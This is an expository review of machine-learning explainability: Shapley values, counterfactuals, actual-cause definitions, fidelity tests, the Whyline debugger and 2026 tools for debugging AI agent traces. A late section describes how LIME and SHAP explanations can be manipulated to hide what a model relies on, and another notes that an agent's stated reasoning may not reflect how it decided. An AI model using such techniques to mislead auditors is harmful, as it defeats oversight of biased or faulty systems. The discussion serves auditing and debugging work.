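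φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, S is any set of inputs without *i*, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. The second is the change in output when *i* is added to S.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) apply Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP. They show that, among all explanations that give each input a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The baseline plus the scores must equal the output exactly. Absent inputs must get a score of zero. And if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall.

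Lundberg and Lee also found a way to weight cases so that a LIME-style surrogate returns Shapley values. For three inputs, it gives equal weight to the six cases in which one or two conditions hold, and forces the surrogate to be exact when none or all hold. The surrogate with weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 is exact when all three conditions hold, but gives −0.25 instead of 0 when none does. Making it exact in that case too changes its weights to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

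This result does not determine the baseline, which can matter more than the formula. SHAP usually compares an output with the model's average output. If all eight braking cases are equally common, the average is 3/8, and the values become 11/24 for the obstacle and 1/12 for each of the others. A driver might also ask why the car braked for this obstacle when it had ignored one on a slow, dry drive. With that drive as the baseline, speed and wetness score 1/2 each and the obstacle scores 0, because it was present both times. The baseline therefore serves as the foil in a contrastive question, and users cannot interpret the scores if the interface hides it.

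Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because each extra input doubles the number of combinations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing them is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical tools therefore approximate them. Many assume that the inputs are independent, which would be wrong for the car if drivers slow down in the rain. The software would then give high speed on wet roads too much weight in the average.

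### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. The usual approach is to look for the input closest to the real one that gives a different output. For the car, the smallest change is to remove the obstacle. Lowering the speed or drying the road alone is not enough, because the car would still be on a wet road or still be going fast.

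Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose such explanations to help people understand automated decisions about them, contest those decisions or get different ones in future. Software can search for a counterfactual by running the model on different inputs, so nobody has to inspect the model's internal workings.

The closest counterfactual is not always the most useful. A driver can do little with the knowledge that the car would not have braked if there had been no obstacle. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, discuss software that detects abnormal blood glucose. A warning alone may not help a patient prevent the next episode, but a counterfactual can show what the patient might change. This works only if the software limits its search to things the patient can change.

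Software can also offer several counterfactuals. Cappuccio and colleagues mention DiCE, which generates a varied set of them. For the car, a second counterfactual would be a low speed on a dry road. It requires two changes, but it shows that speed and wetness played a part, which "no obstacle" does not.

### Deciding what counts as a cause

Speed and wetness were each enough to make the car brake, so neither made a difference by itself. Still, it would be odd to conclude that neither had anything to do with the braking, because the car would have driven on if neither had been present. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and formal definitions of actual cause were made for such cases. An actual cause is a cause of one particular event, rather than something that tends to produce such events.

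The simplest definition is the but-for test, which the philosopher David Lewis and others advocated. Under this test, something is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it, so the obstacle is the only cause of the braking. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) uses a forest fire to show the problem with this test. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

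The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an alternative in *Causes and Explanations*. They describe a situation by equations that relate its variables, and they allow the test to be applied under imagined changes to the circumstances. If the lightning had not struck, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match is a cause, and the lightning is a cause by the same reasoning. The car's braking would have depended on the speed if the road had been dry, and on the road if the speed had been low. The obstacle, the high speed and the wet road are therefore each a cause.

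The definition must limit what one may imagine, because otherwise far too much would count as a cause. It must also exclude irrelevant events from a cause. Otherwise, *Causes and Explanations* notes, lighting a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire. Halpern and Pearl later updated their definition, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the updated version by far the best known. Both versions give the same results for the forest fire and the car.

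*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives a different definition, which allows other circumstances to be held fixed only as they actually were. Changing only the speed or only the road does not stop the car from braking, but changing both does. High speed and a wet road are therefore a cause only as a pair, and each is part of that cause. The obstacle is a cause by itself.

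*What caused what?* (2017) objects that the modified verdict arguably gets the logic backwards, because it treats two conditions as a joint cause precisely when either would have been enough. The objection has some force if the purpose is to list everything that could have produced the outcome by itself. But the modified verdict is more helpful for preventing a repetition, because both conditions have to change to keep the car from braking for such an obstacle.

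The answer also depends on how one describes the outcome. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, heavy rain in April delays a forest fire from May to June. The rain caused the forest to burn in June rather than May, but it did not cause the forest to burn. Likewise, asking why the car braked at all may produce a different answer from asking why it braked at that moment.

All these definitions require a correct model of what depends on what. For the braking software, the code is that model, because it determines exactly how the output depends on the three conditions. To explain events outside the software, such as the road being wet or the driver going fast, someone has to build the model, and people may disagree about it.

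### Answers for drivers and engineers

The methods give different answers about the car because they answer different questions.

| Method | Question | Answer for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic slice | Which steps produced the output? | Those that checked the obstacle and the speed |
| Justification, as in XPLAIN | Why is the rule reasonable? | Fast cars and cars on wet roads need more room to stop |
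| Linear surrogate | How does the output vary across similar cases? | Obstacle 0.75, speed 0.25, wetness 0.25 |
| Shapley values | How much did each input contribute, compared with a baseline? | Obstacle 2/3, speed 1/6, wetness 1/6 |
| Smallest counterfactual | What is the least that would have had to differ? | No obstacle |
| Actual cause, updated definition | Which conditions were causes, even if another would have been enough? | All three |

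The counterfactual is the best choice for a driver who has just felt the car brake. "Obstacle ahead" is quick to read and answers the most likely question, why the car braked instead of driving on. Fractions such as 2/3 and 1/6 would only distract. Later, the driver may wonder whether driving more slowly would have prevented the braking. The slice would be misleading, because it includes the speed and leaves out the road. The interface should instead rerun the rule with a low speed and report that the car would have braked anyway because the road was wet.

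An engineer looking for a fault in the braking code should start with the slice, which points to particular lines and sensor readings. But the slice from this drive cannot reveal a broken road sensor, because the program never used that reading. To find out whether the sensor could have affected the decision, the engineer has to change the speed and run the program again, as the definitions of actual cause require. If the braking decision came from a neural network, surrogates and Shapley values would be more practical. The engineer could compute them for many drives and look for inputs that affect the decision but should not, like the word "Posting" in the classifier of online posts.

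## How can an explanation be checked against the system it describes?

Readers can check an explanation of the braking rule against the rule's ten lines of code. They can't do this with a neural network, because nobody can directly read what it relied on, which is also why it needs an explanation. Researchers therefore test an explanation's fidelity indirectly, though a bad explanation can pass any of the tests they use. They compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's, remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highly, plant a cue in the data, or scramble the model to see whether the explanation changes.

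### Agreement between a surrogate and its model

The usual test of a surrogate, such as the linear models that LIME fits, is to run it and the original model on many inputs and measure how far apart their outputs are. A small average gap shows that the surrogate predicts the model's outputs well on those inputs, but the two may still use different information. For example, a surrogate could use postcodes where the model uses income, and their outputs would agree as long as postcode closely predicted income. The surrogate may also be wrong about the one case the user asked about.

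Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measured how often explanations mislead about the user's case. In their example, a lender approves a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant earns at least 65,000 and has a debt ratio of at most 30%. If the model would refuse 2% of the comparable applicants who meet both conditions, the explanation has a relevance error of 0.02. For a linear explanation, the error is calculated over all cases to which the explanation gives the same score as the user's case.

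Koriche and colleagues trained small neural networks on 16 datasets and explained ten cases from each, using at most five inputs per explanation. The output of LIME's surrogate differed from the network's in all 160 cases, and in 7 of the 80 classification cases it was off by more than half the distance between the two classes. They also built two methods that force the surrogate to match the network exactly in the case being explained. On most datasets, LIME agreed better with the network on average than these methods did, but its relevance error was higher than that of the more exact method on 15 datasets and equal on the other. On a credit-approval dataset, 4.3% of the cases that were indistinguishable from the one being explained under LIME's explanations would have received a different decision, compared with 0.7% for the more exact method.

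Matching the model in the user's case also provides a guarantee:

R ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × F

R is the relevance error, F is the average disagreement between surrogate and model, *k* is the number of inputs in the explanation, and σ is how tightly the sampled cases cluster around the user's. With five inputs and σ = 1, R is at most about 4.8 times F. LIME has no such guarantee, and its ratio of R to F reached 5.2 on the dataset with the most inputs. More samples did not help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, their methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

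The methods that did best on relevance error were designed to lower it, so that result is not surprising. But LIME's 160 misses don't depend on the choice of measure, and a developer can detect such a miss by comparing the two outputs for the user's case.

### Removing the inputs ranked important

To test a ranking of inputs, researchers remove the inputs in order of rank and run the model again. For a picture, they might replace the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour. If the output changes after fewer removals than it does when inputs are removed in random order, the ranking has identified inputs that the model is sensitive to.

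However, the model may be reacting to the damage itself. A photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output might change even if the missing pixels carried no useful information. The test can also miss an input's influence when another input is enough to produce the same output. In the braking example, removing the high speed changes nothing while the road is wet.

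Remove and Retrain avoids testing a model on unfamiliar pictures by training a new one without the top-ranked inputs. If accuracy falls, those inputs held information that the rest did not. But this result is about the data and the new model, and the model in use may have relied on something else. People who need explanations also often lack access to the model they would have to retrain, according to *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022).

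### Planting a known answer

Researchers can check an explanation by testing it on data made so that they know where the evidence is. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, compared two kinds of heat map for a network that detects lesions. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion at a known position. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see what changes, matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's main patterns of activity.

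Lago and colleagues rightly classify checking a heat map against the position of the lesion as a test of plausibility. The lesion's position shows which part of the image the network should use. If the network had learned to use something else, a faithful heat map would highlight that instead of the lesion.

A planted cue tests fidelity only if researchers know that the model uses it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts that often indicated the right answer: a coloured square in the corner, a matching background or a tint over the whole picture. They then tested the networks on the clothes alone and on the shortcut alone. A standard network trained with the coloured squares was more accurate on the squares alone than on the clothes alone, so a faithful explanation should highlight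 the square.

The experiment compared ways of training a network to use the right evidence. One method penalised the network when its explanations highlighted anything outside the object. This made the explanations more plausible, raising the share of the scores that fell on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcuts no longer matched the answers, accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures of the object alone improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points but had less effect on plausibility.

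Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity with a removal test, and it did not reliably follow either of these. When the background matched the class in 95% of the training pictures, training on the object alone made the network more robust and more reliant on the clothes, but the fidelity scores of all six explanation methods fell. When coloured squares matched the class equally often, a combination of training methods increased robustness, reliance on the clothes and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suspect that the explanations shifted towards the object more than the network's behaviour did. The removal test may also be part of the reason, and they call for more work on whether such tests capture the right notion of fidelity.

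An explanation can also score well because it highlights the square that a badly trained network relies on, so high fidelity is no evidence that a model is sound. A method that finds a planted square may still miss an unknown shortcut in another model, especially one spread over the whole picture like the tint.

### Randomising the model

A heat map can look convincing just because it traces the outlines of whatever is in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A heat map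 that stays the same despite these changes cannot explain what the network learned.

Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while working back through the network, failed. Its heat maps did not change no matter how much of the network was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

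Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. After several blocks of the network were randomized, its pictures still showed the shape of a bird, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. Someone comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed the difference.

An explanation that passes the test depends on what the model learned, but it can still be wrong. Failing the test is not conclusive either, because the results depend on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

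The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the heat maps of a new image classifier. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods that fail it do very well on other measures, so developers cannot rely on one score.

### When explanations of the same output disagree

Many practitioners run several explanation methods and compare the results. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always did this, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

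Krishna and colleagues measured how much explanation methods disagree by applying six of them to models for tables, text and pictures. For a classifier of news articles, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of these words. For pictures, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when they scored whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001). Disagreement tended to be worse for models with more inputs.

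In one study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Conflicting explanations can both be accurate, because the methods answer different questions, as they did about the braking car. On tabular data, the gradient-based methods formed two pairs. The methods in each pair consistently agreed with each other but not with those in the other pair, as one would expect if each pair measures something different. Still, a user who doesn't know what a score measures has no sound way to choose between the explanations.

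Agreement between explanations is also weak evidence that they are correct, since similar methods may share a fault. When training a model, developers can even control how much its explanations disagree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows.

When inputs overlap, a ranking of their importance can't always be both correct and stable. Suppose a lender records both salary and income tax, which rise and fall together. Two equally accurate models might differ in which of the two they mainly rely on. If the lender replaces one model with the other, the ranking has to change to stay correct, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this holds for any method of ranking inputs, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

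### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Even a correctly computed attribution may not answer the question people have. A rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, but a positive score for income may not mean that it would. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large class of methods, using the score to answer such a question can be no better than guessing.

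The theorem covers methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that have two properties. First, their scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Second, if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's own effect.

The problem already appears with a single input, because its score then has to equal the whole difference:

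φ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Suppose a model gives an applicant who earns 40,000 a 60% chance of approval, and the average chance is 50%. The score for income is 0.1. A second model with the same average also gives the applicant 60%, so its score is 0.1 too. But around 40,000, the chance rises with income in the first model and falls in the second, so the score can't be used to tell the models apart. The proof extends this to any two ways of behaving near the applicant's case, by adjusting the models further away from that case until their scores match.

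Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test. The user has only the score and must decide whether, for instance, the chance rises with income. Specificity is the probability of accepting this when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false, each for the least favourable model. Under the theorem's assumptions:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

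Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes values further away. It also assumes that the models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as reasonably large neural networks are. It does not apply to linear models, for which the usual methods give the right answer, or to the braking rule, whose inputs are yes-or-no conditions.

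To see whether the methods work better on real models than on the least favourable ones, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which way to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

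One suggested way to check an explanation is to change the input and run the model again. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to any of ten pixels in a watermark, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting a response. This assumes a limit on how abruptly the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. But a few runs may be enough for a question about one applicant's income.

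### Explanations that hide what a model relies on

A developer can also build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on. Krishna and colleagues cite demonstrations that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated in this way, and warn that misleading explanations could lead people to deploy racially biased models. These methods are vulnerable because they query the model with artificial inputs, which the model may respond to differently from real cases. An explanation can then be accurate for the artificial inputs but wrong about the decisions that affect people.

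Testing the surrogate on additional artificial inputs would not expose this and might even produce a good score. An auditor has a better chance with realistic cases that differ only in the suspect input, such as two loan applications that are identical except for race. Even this comparison could miss a model that uses postcodes as a substitute for race.

Explanations can also become misleading without any intent to deceive. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained models with a penalty for explanations that highlighted the wrong pixels, the explanations often improved more than the models' behaviour did. A developer who trains a model this way cannot use the same explanations as independent evidence that the model has stopped using a shortcut.

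### Using a readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, people should use interpretable models, such as short lists of rules, instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, so the model would be unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong about some cases. If it matches the model 90% of the time, users cannot tell whether their case is in the other 10%.

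Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate, contrary to common belief. For tables of meaningful data, such as ages and criminal records, Rudin finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Rudin expects such results because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

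The argument is strong for loans and bail, where the inputs are few and mistakes do serious harm. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well. Developers would then have to look for an interpretable model, which Rudin concedes can take considerable effort and expertise.

The case for readable models is weaker for pictures and language. Lago and colleagues write that earlier programs with hand-designed features were easy to understand but limited, and that deep networks were more accurate than anything before them. No readable model can write software or hold a conversation as well as a large language model, so people who want those abilities have to accept partial explanations.

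An explanation can also be partial without being false. "The model would have approved this application at an income of 45,000" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but anyone who can run the model can check whether it is true. Rudin's objection applies much more strongly to a surrogate that people use in place of the whole model.

Not everyone understands a readable model. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research that people can usually process only four or five interacting variables at once, so they may be able to read each rule in a list of hundreds without understanding the whole list. Some models first score human concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then decide from those scores, but the scores can carry information that the concept names do not reveal. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable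 models made people less able to detect and correct the model's mistakes. A lender that switches to a readable model therefore still has to test whether its staff notice the model's mistakes.

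## Do inspection tools help engineers find faults?

An accurate explanation may not lead an engineer to the fault. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers give people a system that misbehaves and count how many find the cause. Many studies measure something easier, such as how quickly people can answer questions about a run, but a tool can speed up those answers without helping anyone find more faults.

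### Asking a program why

Programmers who see something wrong on the screen usually have to guess which code is responsible. They check the guess by printing values or by setting a breakpoint, which pauses the program at a chosen line. Wrong guesses can also lead to new errors. Ko and Myers (2004) report in *Designing the Whyline* that half of all errors in the programs they had studied came from false assumptions people made while debugging earlier errors.

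Their debugger, the Whyline, starts from the output instead. The first version was for Alice, a language for building interactive 3D worlds. A participant they call Ellen was writing a Pac-Man game in which Pac should shrink when a ghost touches it. When Pac did not shrink, Ellen pressed a "why" button and chose a question asking why not from a menu built from the program. The Whyline used program slicing to find the events that had prevented the change and showed them on a timeline. A condition had been false because Pac had already eaten the big dot, after which the ghost stops chasing. The code was doing what Ellen had written, and without the answer Ellen might have searched for a bug that did not exist.

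Five master's students had 90 minutes to build a six-part game using the Whyline. They finished 3.2 parts on average, compared with 2.25 for four students who had attempted the same game without it in an earlier study. On six debugging problems that were identical in both studies, the Whyline cut the time spent by an average factor of 7.8. These effects are large, but the design is weak because only nine people took part, they were not randomly assigned to groups, and Ko and Myers kept improving the tool between sessions. It was useful for none of the first participant's three questions and for all five of the last participant's.

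The version for Java, a language that professionals use, got a better test. A programmer records a run, moves a slider to the moment the problem appeared and clicks on the wrong output, such as a line in the wrong colour, to see a list of questions about it. In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009), Ko and Myers asked 20 master's students in software engineering, who had a median of 1.5 years in industry, to diagnose two real bugs in ArgoUML, an open-source design program with 150,000 lines of code that none of them knew. Ten had the Whyline and ten a breakpoint debugger built into the same interface, so the groups differed only in their debugging tools. Everyone had 30 minutes per bug.

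The first task was to remove a checkbox that no longer did anything. Searching the code for its label did not work, because the program kept its labels in a compressed file. All ten Whyline users succeeded, compared with three of the ten people in the other group, and took about half as long. In the second task, a list left out one of two classes with the same name, because the program collected the names in a set, which discards duplicates. Four Whyline users found the cause, and nobody in the other group did. Ko and Myers report both differences as statistically significant, but the second is borderline, because Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better than the test they used, gives a p-value of about 0.09.

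Logs of what people did suggest that the tool helped by reducing the need to search the code. The control group had breakpoints but mostly searched for likely words, a median of seven times on the first bug and eight on the second, while the Whyline group searched once or less. In an earlier test on a single task, Ko and Myers (2008) found that novices with the Whyline were twice as fast as experts without it.

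Whyline users often found the faulty code but could not tell what was wrong with it. In *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (2010), Ko and Myers attribute this to the tool's lack of information about what the program is supposed to do. The tool traces causes, but whether a behaviour is a bug depends on what was intended. Even a crash can be correct if it prevents something worse. Participants in the Java experiment also rarely asked "why didn't" questions, although these had been more common than "why did" questions in Alice. Some answers took up to a minute to compute, which frustrated the few participants who asked such questions.

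Engineers also use tools that show how a program ran without pointing to a cause. Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen (2010), in *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension*, tested a visualisation of program traces. The group that had it needed 22% less time for a set of comprehension tasks, and its answers were 43% more correct. Better understanding ought to make repair easier, but the Whyline results show that people can still get stuck between understanding a program and repairing it.

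### The move to machine-learning models

Faults in a trained model usually come from what it learned from its data, not from a line of code that an engineer can find, so developers turned to tools that explain the model's outputs. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur and colleagues, studied how data scientists used two of these tools, SHAP and generalised additive models (GAMs). GAMs calculate a separate effect for each input and add the effects up, so people can read each one off a chart. The researchers observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

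A GAM's charts describe the model exactly, so low fidelity cannot explain why people misread them. Kaur and colleagues (2024) later wrote that several studies, of both practitioners and lay users, had found the same misuse and excessive trust, and that people could not judge a model or its data accurately even when given the extra information.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations contain the evidence that an engineer needs. They trained image models on data with planted shortcuts, confirmed that the models relied on them, and tested three kinds of explanation: measures of how strongly a human concept affects the output, rankings of the training examples that influenced it most, and attributions. None was effective when the user did not already know which shortcut to look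 for. Shortcuts that people cannot easily see, such as a blurred background, were the hardest to detect. Attributions also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a shortcut when it did not.

LIME did expose the classifier that relied on the word "Posting", but that fault was easy to recognise because anyone who sees "Posting" in an explanation knows that it has nothing to do with religion. A heat map that highlights the background of a photograph does not show whether the model responds to the objects there, the colour or the blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. It also points out that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods, so the disagreement may partly be about how to measure success.

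Unlike these users, the participants in the Whyline experiments had the advantage of starting with a visible failure and working back from it. A model with a hidden shortcut may give correct answers throughout testing, so the engineer has no visible failure to trace.

### What the trace of an AI agent contains

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. An ordinary program, known as the agent program or scaffold, sends the model a prompt, runs whatever tool the reply asks for, and puts the result into the next prompt. The ordered record of these steps is the agent's trace. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides each step into four parts: the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action taken, and the result from the environment. For an agent that is repairing a program, these might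 be a paragraph about a failing test, a proposal to edit a file, the edit command, and the message that the file has changed. The reasoning may or may not truthfully describe how the model decided.

Logging software adds times, costs and identifiers that link each call to its run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes this structured data from the prompts, replies and tool outputs, which are mostly free text. Engineers can easily filter a log by cost or duration, but a person or program has to read the text. Some logs also record what the agent had permission to do, which matters when engineers ask whether an action should have been possible.

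Agent runs produce a lot of text. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites averages of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens per run, depending on the agent (a token is a word or part of one). Huo and colleagues note that an agent working on a reported software problem often takes more than 40 steps, and that one processing a loan application with many documents might make hundreds of calls through several sub-agents.

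Even so, a trace can leave out the fact an engineer needs to find a fault. RepairAgent, an agent that fixes Java programs, once called a tool to change some code and got a message that the change had succeeded. Because of a bug in the agent program, the change never reached the files. The log recorded the message, so a reader had no reason to doubt it. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 experienced users of coding agents who worried about this kind of gap. They doubted the summaries that agents write of their own work and wanted records of observable actions instead.

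### Where a failure shows and where it starts

A conventional program often stops with an error where something goes wrong, but an agent can carry on. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands its instructions in the first step and builds on the mistake until it gets stuck in an endless loop. The loop is easy to see, but the step an engineer needs to correct is at the start of the trace. In other cases the agent finishes normally and delivers a wrong result, so no step looks like a failure.

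A run that Yan and colleagues describe shows how misleading the visible errors can be. A user asked an agent to compare two ways of building a chat interface and to present the comparison as a web page. The page never appeared. Three steps in the trace were marked as failed:

- a web search had exceeded its rate limit;
- a command was too long for the system to accept;
- a call to the tool for writing files was invalid.

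The first error was harmless, since the later searches worked, but an engineer who began with that red mark would have investigated the search service. The other two errors occurred because the agent had no access to the tool for writing files, a cause that was not itself a step in the trace. The agent first tried to save its notes by pasting all of them into a single command. When the system rejected that, it called the tool it did not have. The remedy was to change the agent's settings.

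An agent's failure is also harder to reproduce than an ordinary program's. A programmer can rerun the ten lines of the braking rule and get the same result every time, but a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so an agent that failed once may succeed the next time even though nobody has changed anything. Huo and colleagues point out that developers may then be unable to tell a real defect from chance or a passing condition in the environment.

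### Stepping through, editing and running again

AgentStepper adapts the breakpoint debugger to agents. Developers insert calls in the agent's code before and after each model prompt and tool use, and the run can pause at any of these points. Hutter and Pradel connected it to three existing agents by changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each. An ordinary debugger can also pause the agent program, but it shows details such as how the program contacts a remote model and little about what the agent was trying to do.

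While a run is paused, the developer can edit it to test different suspicions about what went wrong. If the developer rewrites the prompt and the model then chooses the right tool, the wording was probably at fault. If the developer replaces the model's reply with a correct one and the run still fails, the problem is probably in the agent program or its tools. Editing a tool's output shows how the agent would have responded if, for example, the tool had returned an error message instead of falsely reporting success.

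To make the trace readable, AgentStepper displays it as two chats side by side, one between the agent program and the model and the other between the agent program and the tools. A language model condenses each message to one sentence that focuses on what is new since the previous message, and the full text is available on request. The summary can omit the detail that would have revealed the fault. A separate panel lists every change to the code after each use of a tool. It takes these changes from the files themselves, so a developer can discover that an edit reported as successful changed nothing.

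Other tools let developers return to an earlier point in a run. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) mentions AGDebugger (Epperson and colleagues, 2025), which lets developers edit messages between several agents and reset the team. VibeTrace, built by Yan and colleagues, draws a run as a graph and lets the user start a new branch from any earlier step, keeping everything before it. One user had asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose a visual style without consulting anyone. The user went back to just before the agent started writing code and told it to settle the design first. The new branch kept the agreed list of features, and the agent asked several questions about style before it built anything.

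AgentGUI, by Zhao and colleagues, is for people who supervise many agents at once. It shows each agent at a desk in a drawing of an office. The user can open a desk to see that agent's activity, files and timings, or interrupt the agent with a message.

### What happened when people used these tools

All three 2026 tools have been through a controlled experiment, but the experiments measured different things.

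| Comparison | Participants | Task | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentStepper or raw logs | 12, in two groups | Answer 14 questions about a run | 67% (median score) | 64% |
| AgentStepper or raw logs | 11, in two groups | Identify the bug in two failed runs | 6 of 10 attempts | 2 of 12 attempts |
| VibeTrace or the coding agent's own log | 20, each using both | Answer ten multiple-choice questions | 95% correct, 44 seconds each | 76% correct, 100 seconds each |
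| AgentGUI or an existing dashboard | 8, each using both | Find information about two runs | 93% correct, 90 seconds each | 80% correct, 145 seconds each |

Only the AgentStepper study measured fault finding separately. Its twelve participants were computer science students and doctoral candidates, four of whom had no previous knowledge of language models. They had 12 minutes to find each bug. One was the RepairAgent bug with the false success message. The other stopped a different agent from connecting to its isolated working environment. With AgentStepper, three of five people found each bug, compared with one of six using raw logs.

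Hutter and Pradel report that the difference was significant for both bugs, but the samples are so small that they barely support this. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24 for three out of five against one out of six, and about 0.07 if the two bugs are pooled and every attempt is treated as independent. The explanation for the result is more persuasive than the statistics. The list of code changes showed that RepairAgent's edit had never taken effect, which was very hard to see in the log. The two groups scored almost the same on general understanding, so the tool seems to have helped by showing one particular piece of evidence that the log lacked.

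The participants worked with recorded runs loaded into the debugger, so the experiment provides evidence for the display but little about pausing a live agent or editing its messages. The experiment compared the debugger with plain log files in a text editor. AgentStepper's advantage over commercial log viewers with search and filters could be smaller.

The VibeTrace experiment had more participants and a clearer result, but its ten questions mixed following what the agent did, locating an error and identifying its root cause, and the published averages do not separate these. The questions were also multiple choice, which makes diagnosis easier because participants only have to recognise the right answer. Each question covered a portion of a session that the researchers had picked out, whereas an engineer with a failed run first has to find the relevant portion.

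AgentGUI was tested mainly on looking things up. Two or three of the 14 or 15 questions about each run concerned debugging, and the rest covered details such as how long the agent had spent on a stage or which files it had produced. Participants were faster on average with AgentGUI for every type of question, but the gain was statistically significant only for questions about timings and output files. The difference in accuracy is partly due to one participant who got only half the answers right with the older dashboard.

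These results agree with the older ones for ordinary software on one point, that a good display of a trace saves time. For agents, the evidence on whether it also leads to more correct diagnoses comes from 11 people and two bugs. None of the three experiments required participants to repair a fault in their own agent, which is the job the tools are for.

The AgentStepper participants found the work less frustrating, with an average frustration score of 2.4 out of 7, against 5.4 for the group with raw logs. That could matter in practice, since people may give up on a long log sooner than they would in an experiment. Lower frustration could also make people overconfident, because the AgentStepper participants rated their own success higher even on the comprehension task, where their scores were hardly better.

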